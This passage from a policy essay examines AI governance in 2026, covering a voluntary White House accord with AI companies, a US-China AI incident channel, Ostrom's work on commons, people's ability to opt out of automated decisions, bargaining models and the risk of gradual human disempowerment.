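By November, Amodei had turned to Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That may mostly reflect work done before the first essay, so it doesn't show that the company ignored its own advice, but it suggests how much momentum a slowdown would have to overcome.

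### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came two and a half weeks after Amodei's first essay. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge.

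The accord is voluntary, so only the fear of embarrassment holds the companies to it. It also gives them few ways to check on each other. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, and the auditors report to each company's own board. OpenAI therefore couldn't count on learning whether Anthropic was keeping its word. None of the four measures limits how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply with all of them and still race.

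The government has since begun to fill in the details. Trump announced a task force on October 4, and it had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 its members met the companies and agreed on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim to" have their board committees meet.

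It is too early to call this a failure. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord acknowledges that its measures could become law. If the audits were comparable and other companies could see the results, the accord would provide some of the verification an assurance game requires, though a limit on speed would still have to come from elsewhere.

### Washington and Beijing

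The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That exchange is perhaps the closest step so far to the international effort the July letter asked for.

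These plans don't oblige either country to slow down. The incident channel also depends on governments finding out about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The United States still has no federal law requiring such reports.

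Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government could easily check whether the other was complying, since the same weapon can work with or without a person approving its use. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

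Other decisions that month pointed towards an AI race. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

A warning channel is useful even between countries that are racing to develop AI. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. The channel can keep an accident from starting a conflict, but it gives neither country a reason to slow down.

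### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that pacing would benefit the companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has a reason to favor rules that preserve its lead. Joint standards could also shut out smaller rivals, which is Dale's objection to licensing.

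Whether rules would preserve the leading developer's advantage depends on what they limit. If they limited how capable a model could be before it passed certain safety tests, the leader would have to wait while smaller developers caught up, and its lead would shrink. If they limited how fast anyone could improve, developers would keep their relative positions. Dale could support the first kind of rule for the same reason he would oppose the second. Karpf's question about who should set the pace would remain, and a public agency has a better claim to do it than the companies.

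Antitrust law could stop the companies from coordinating in any case. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices and make products worse. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this might rule out a coordinated, verified pause, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Critics of the industry should welcome this obstacle, because if companies need the government's permission to coordinate, the government can demand something in return, such as public audit results or protection for smaller competitors.

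The other worry is that American restraint would help China, whose developers release models that anyone can download and, according to Axios, are closing the gap. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. This works only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead, and people disagree about how large the lead is. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, agrees that America is ahead but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

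The chip restrictions that make mutual pacing seem safe to the United States also make it less attractive to China, which would have to accept second place if it slowed down under them. Alberto quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". If mutual pacing is worth only 2 to China instead of 4, China would do better by racing (3) even if it fully trusted the Americans. The United States could offer China something for slowing down, perhaps access to some of those chips, but in November it was moving the other way.

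### Groups that have kept their agreements

Some groups escape these traps without a government forcing them to. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation canals. Each person could gain by taking a little more, but all would lose if everyone did. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from grazing more cows on the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbors could easily check by counting the cows.

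In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom and two colleagues also tested cooperation in the laboratory. Players shared a resource that lost value if they overused it. When they couldn't talk, they earned about a fifth of what they could have earned together. When they could talk repeatedly, they earned almost three-quarters. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned over 90%. The fines worked much less well when players couldn't talk.

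Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet, based on the villages that succeeded and those that failed. Six of them apply most directly to frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| It is clear who belongs and what they share | There are few frontier developers, but no agreed measure of their pace |
| The people who must follow the rules help write them | The companies do; the public mostly doesn't |
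| Monitors answer to the whole group | Auditors report to each company's own board |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations | The accord has none |
| Members can settle disputes cheaply | The accord has no procedure for this |
| Outside authorities allow the group to govern itself | Antitrust law may not |

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox and colleagues examined 91 later studies and found good support for Ostrom's conditions. But most of these communities were small, and many had decades to correct their mistakes. AI training runs are also much harder to observe than grazing cattle. And villagers who ruined a pasture mostly harmed themselves, whereas careless AI developers could harm people who had no part in the agreement. So Ostrom's evidence can't justify leaving AI companies to govern themselves.

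It does show that people can cooperate even when each is tempted not to. The villages had monitors everyone could trust and small penalties that were hard to avoid, and they rarely relied on severe punishments. This suggests that the six companies that signed the accord could begin with a shared auditor and a fine for reporting incidents late, without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

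## What changes when people cannot opt out

A farmer in Törbel who disliked the grazing rules could sell his cows. People who dislike how their society uses AI may have no similar way out, because their bank, employer and benefits office may all use it. Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that dissenters cannot leave. This threatens legitimacy, because people accept losing a vote more easily when they can escape the result.

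*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of this problem. Someone who sees a company, club or country getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes them stay and complain longer than they otherwise would.

Hirschman noticed that when people can leave easily, the pressure from complaints can weaken. In Nigeria, businesses unhappy with the state railway switched to trucks. The railway lost the customers most likely to complain, and it had little reason to improve because the government covered its losses. Public schools can decline in the same way when the most demanding parents move their children to private ones. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), adds that school officials might even welcome having fewer complaints.

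### Five ways out of AI

The easiest way to opt out of AI is to refuse to use AI products. About half of American voters rarely or never used AI in late 2025, so this was still possible. But a person who never opens a chatbot can't stop an insurer from using AI to assess her claim. Refusing may also become harder as other people adopt AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which people could reach parts of culture only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. The Swiss citizens' assembly wanted people to remain free not to use AI.

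In some places, a person can also refuse a decision made by a machine. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law generally bars companies and governments from leaving a decision with serious effects on someone entirely to a machine. Under some exceptions, the person can demand human intervention. But according to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the article doesn't apply if a human with the power to change the result actually reviews it. It also doesn't usually cover software that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter. The EU's highest court closed part of this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score counts as a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

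A human reviewer may not be much protection. A reviewer who has two minutes per file and sees the machine's answer first will probably agree with it most of the time. In September 2025 the EU's data protection supervisor published a report on common but flawed assumptions about human oversight (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

California's right to opt out of automated decisions has a large exception. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a business can deny the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The law firm Littler notes that these duties don't apply to employers until January 1, 2027, the same day Colorado's new law takes effect.

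Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use such rights. Evidence from New York City suggests that many people never hear of them. Since 2023, the city has required employers that screen applicants with certain software to tell them and explain how to request an alternative, although employers don't have to provide one. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found notices from only 13. Some of the others may not have used such software, but employers could also decide for themselves whether the law covered them.

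The third way to opt out is to quit or refuse to work. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI. They won because the studios still needed scripts that only they could write. AI researchers may now have more bargaining power than any other workers. OpenAI's employees, for instance, got the company's president to drop a planned political donation. But AI is taking over some of the researchers' work too.

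People can also move to a place with different rules. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. If one town has cameras in its schools and another doesn't, parents can choose between them without having to agree. Tiebout assumed that people could move freely, knew what each town offered, had many towns to choose from and didn't need to live near a job. He also assumed that one town's choices didn't affect another's. Moving is costly, and only 2% to 3% of Americans move to another state each year. The last assumption fails for frontier AI because a model's dangers cross state lines.

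Finally, a whole society may be able to opt out by reversing its own choice. Italy's data protection authority effectively shut ChatGPT out of the country in March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. Italy could do this with little disruption because few Italians depended on ChatGPT yet. A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on AI would find it much harder. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy.

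Premise 5 is therefore too strong for AI in general, because people can still refuse many products and contest some decisions. But the premise is close to true for the dangers Ruth fears most, since none of the first four exits would let her escape them.

### Why an unused exit still matters

Being able to opt out of a deal can get people better terms even if they never do it, because the other side knows they could. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives a way to calculate how much this helps. Suppose the public and AI developers are negotiating over how to divide gains worth 100, and each would get 30 without a deal. What a side would get without a deal is called its outside option. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of what each side gains over its outside option. If p is the public's share, this product is (p − 30) × (100 − p − 30), which is largest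 when p is 50.

Each side gets its outside option plus half of what is left. The two outside options are worth 30 each, which leaves 40 of the total 100, so each side gets 30 + 20 = 50. If the public's option falls to 0, 70 is left, so the public gets 0 + 35 = 35 and the developers get 30 + 35 = 65. The public loses 15 even though the two sides reach a deal in both cases.

Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions: no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off, parties in identical positions get the same, changing the units of measurement doesn't change the deal, and neither does removing an option that nobody would have chosen. The example also assumes that both sides know each other's options, can make binding agreements, and value each unit of the gains equally. The strongest assumption is that "the public" bargains as a single party. Olson's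 work on large groups gives reason to doubt this.

Other models give exit less weight. If the parties take turns making offers and can each expect 50 by staying, neither can credibly threaten to leave for 30. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) that people's bargains fitted this prediction better than a formula that always adds half the surplus to the outside option. In such a model, the outcome depends on how well each side can live with the dispute while it continues. That puts Leon at a disadvantage, because developers can keep selling their products while Congress argues, but the job applicants he worries about keep being rejected.

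### The exits that companies keep

Companies have outside options too. Suppose developers could get 50 instead of 30 by moving their data centers abroad.

| Public's outside option | Developers' outside option | Public gets | Developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The developers gain most when they can leave and the public can't. Something similar happened in Sweden, where the Wallenberg family controlled 40% of the stock market. Schoppa writes that even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. The family didn't have to threaten anyone, so an observer might not have noticed its power.

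AI developers that move their data centers abroad for cheaper electricity may still be subject to the laws of the places they leave. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they train it, so a developer would have to give up European customers to escape it. Companies do sometimes hold products back. Meta said in 2024 that it wouldn't release a new version of its Llama models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. But abandoning a large market is expensive, so developers have a weaker exit option than their ability to move data centers might suggest.

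A company's bargaining power also changes over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon observed that foreign mining companies could demand generous terms before they built a mine, but governments could demand more afterwards because the companies could not move it. A company can't move a data center once it is built either, although it can move the chips. A town should therefore fix its conditions in the original permit only if it expects to be weaker later, and otherwise keep the right to revise them, while the company will want the opposite in each case.

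### If governments and firms no longer need people

Most people don't own anything like the Wallenbergs' fortune, but governments and firms depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence without any sudden takeover by machines. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their shared reasoning goes roughly like this:

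1. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will be able to do nearly all of that work.
3. Competition will push governments and firms to let it.
4. People who are no longer needed will lose the power to make demands.
5. These losses will feed each other until nobody can reverse them.

History partly supports the claim about dependence. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. But dependence on labor can't be the whole explanation. Most Americans over 65 are retired and can't strike, yet Congress is afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that workers still pay for those pensions and mostly expect to retire one day. The example of retirees therefore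 shows that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs, but not that votes would be enough if hardly anyone's labor were needed.

The evidence on jobs doesn't yet show the change that the argument predicts. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. The decline might partly reflect other changes in hiring, and it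 concerns one age group. It would also fit an early stage of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can replace experienced staff.

Drago and Laine offer a test based on where governments get their revenue. They compare AI to oil, which lets some governments pay their bills without taxing ordinary citizens. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. If rich countries start to rely on AI companies for revenue the way oil states rely on oil, the curse is taking hold. The United States is far from that point. In 2024, its federal government raised more than 80% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes.

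Critics most dispute the claim about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and countries to face the same pressure from their rivals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence can organize, and fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology itself does. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch or reverse, rather than a steady decline. The votes against data centers are a small example of such resistance.

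The possibility that people would resist is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default, but past movements succeeded while factories still needed workers and armies still needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need, so past successes can't show that resistance would work without it. People would have to resist early, while they still have leverage.

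Whether people who cannot opt out would lose the power to make demands depends on what the government values. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a formal model. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by closing the office where she could speak to a human caseworker. Suppose protesting lowers her payoff by 0.3, and her best way of doing without the government is worth 0.2 to her, compared with 0 for putting up with the loss.

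If the government values her continued support at 1.5, she protests and it reopens the office, because her support is worth more to it than the savings from closing it. If AI reduces the value of her support to 0.8, the government would ignore a protest, so she leaves at once. If leaving is worth nothing to her, she neither protests nor leaves, however much the government values her support, and it keeps the savings. In this model, protest works only for people whom the government needs and who could also go elsewhere.

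Clark and colleagues count voting against the government as a form of exit, so their model leaves more hope for people in democracies than it first seems to. A government that has no use for a citizen's labor may still need her vote. AI would have to weaken elections as well as wages before her position became hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might do both, for instance if politicians came to rely on it for advice that neither they nor voters could understand.

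Oil states show how differently governments can treat people whose taxes they don't need. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Oman's rulers seem to have spent more on their people because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

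Norway is more encouraging. It was a stable democracy with a capable, honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its citizens have since shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works like oil, the strength of a country's institutions before its economy stops needing workers could matter more than anything it does afterwards. But AI may not work quite like oil, because even Norway's government still needs people to teach, nurse and drill.

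The claim that the losses would become irreversible has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible loop in which companies enriched by AI use their money to shape laws and public opinion, and grow richer as a result. That loop could be strong without being permanent, and nobody has observed a society that no longer needed its people. The possibility is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, but it is serious enough to justify tracking tax revenue and wages.

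### Whether rules without an exit need near-unanimous consent

When people cannot opt out, one response is to demand more agreement. Some philosophers have argued that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its laws. David Hume mocked this idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), comparing a poor peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. If staying doesn't count as consent when leaving is impossible, perhaps a law on AI is legitimate only if nearly everyone actually agrees to it.

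The economist James Buchanan and the legal scholar Gordon Tullock gave this view a more practical form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The larger the majority a law requires, the less each person needs to fear what others might impose on her, but the longer bargaining takes. A group should therefore require a larger majority where a bad decision would do more harm. Since people can't escape a bad decision about frontier AI, such decisions seem to require a very large majority.

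But people can't opt out of frontier AI either. If an audit law needed 90% support, Nina and a little over 10% of voters could block it, leaving everyone else exposed to models they never agreed to. If being unable to opt out makes an audit law illegitimate without near-unanimous consent, it should make releasing an unaudited model without that consent illegitimate too. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both regulating AI and leaving it unregulated.

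An ordinary majority at least doesn't let 10% of voters decide for the other 90%. But the near-unanimity view is right that losing matters more when people can neither leave nor try again. That supports a higher bar for decisions nobody can reverse, whether they restrict AI or expand its use, rather than for every law about AI.

### Whether people speak up when they are trapped

The opposing argument is that losing the ability to leave could help democracy, because people who can't leave have more reason to complain. Schoppa argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so when some people can leave and most can't.

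Schoppa thinks that Clark and colleagues overlook how people start to protest together. People are reluctant to join a protest that might fail, but many will join if they expect others to. A sudden loss that everyone shares can change those expectations. In one example he discusses, a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise water fees fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so an increase that size could lead a quiet population to protest.

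In most cases, it seems that only some people can opt out of AI. People with money may be able to pay for a human doctor, a lawyer who will contest a refused loan or a school without cameras. They are also the people senators are most likely to listen to. If they opt out one by one, those who remain will have the most to complain about and the least influence, as with Hirschman's railway. A right to refuse automated decisions protects the people who use it, but it could also mean losing the complaints that would have improved the system for everyone.

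A government could reduce this side effect by requiring businesses to report how many people opted out or appealed, and how many decisions a human reversed and why. Other people could then use evidence from refusals that would otherwise stay private. The reports would also provide missing information about these rights.

Schoppa and Clark and colleagues can both be right, because Schoppa's argument is about how people organize and the other is about whether a government listens once they have. People near a proposed data center had a strong reason to organize, since many owned homes they would struggle to sell, and a ballot measure forced their governments to listen. Without the ballot, the same anger might have achieved little. Losing the ability to opt out can therefore strengthen democracy as long as elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which people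 would have every reason to speak up but couldn't make anyone respond.

### Choices that nobody can undo

Even a large majority can be wrong, so it is worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Suppose a government could hand its benefits decisions to an AI system, with a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 80 units of harm. If the government dismisses its caseworkers and can never rehire them, the change is worth 10 units on average (half of 100 minus half of 80), so it looks worthwhile.

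Now suppose the government could keep enough caseworkers to switch back, at a cost of 15. If the system works, the result is 100 − 15 = 85. If it fails, the government switches back before the harm occurs and loses only the 15. The average is 35, so the caseworkers are well worth their cost even though they might never be needed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this kind of benefit in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), when discussing whether to develop wild land.

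The calculation depends on the government noticing the failure in time, and it might not. As David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is expensive. The government can make later change easier by keeping trained staff and a working alternative, and by requiring the legislature to renew an automated system every few years.

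Waiting in order to keep choices open can also cause irreversible losses. Nina could point out that if a pause delays a cancer drug by three years, the patients who die in the meantime will never benefit from it. Ruth would reply that a catastrophe would leave no patients to treat. They disagree about how likely each loss is, so a rule to "avoid the irreversible" can't settle whether to pause frontier AI.

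It works better where switching back is possible and not too expensive. Leon, Dale and even Nina could agree to keep the caseworkers: Leon because an applicant may need a human to hear her appeal, Dale because the government shouldn't depend on one supplier, and Nina because it is safer to adopt a system that people can switch off.
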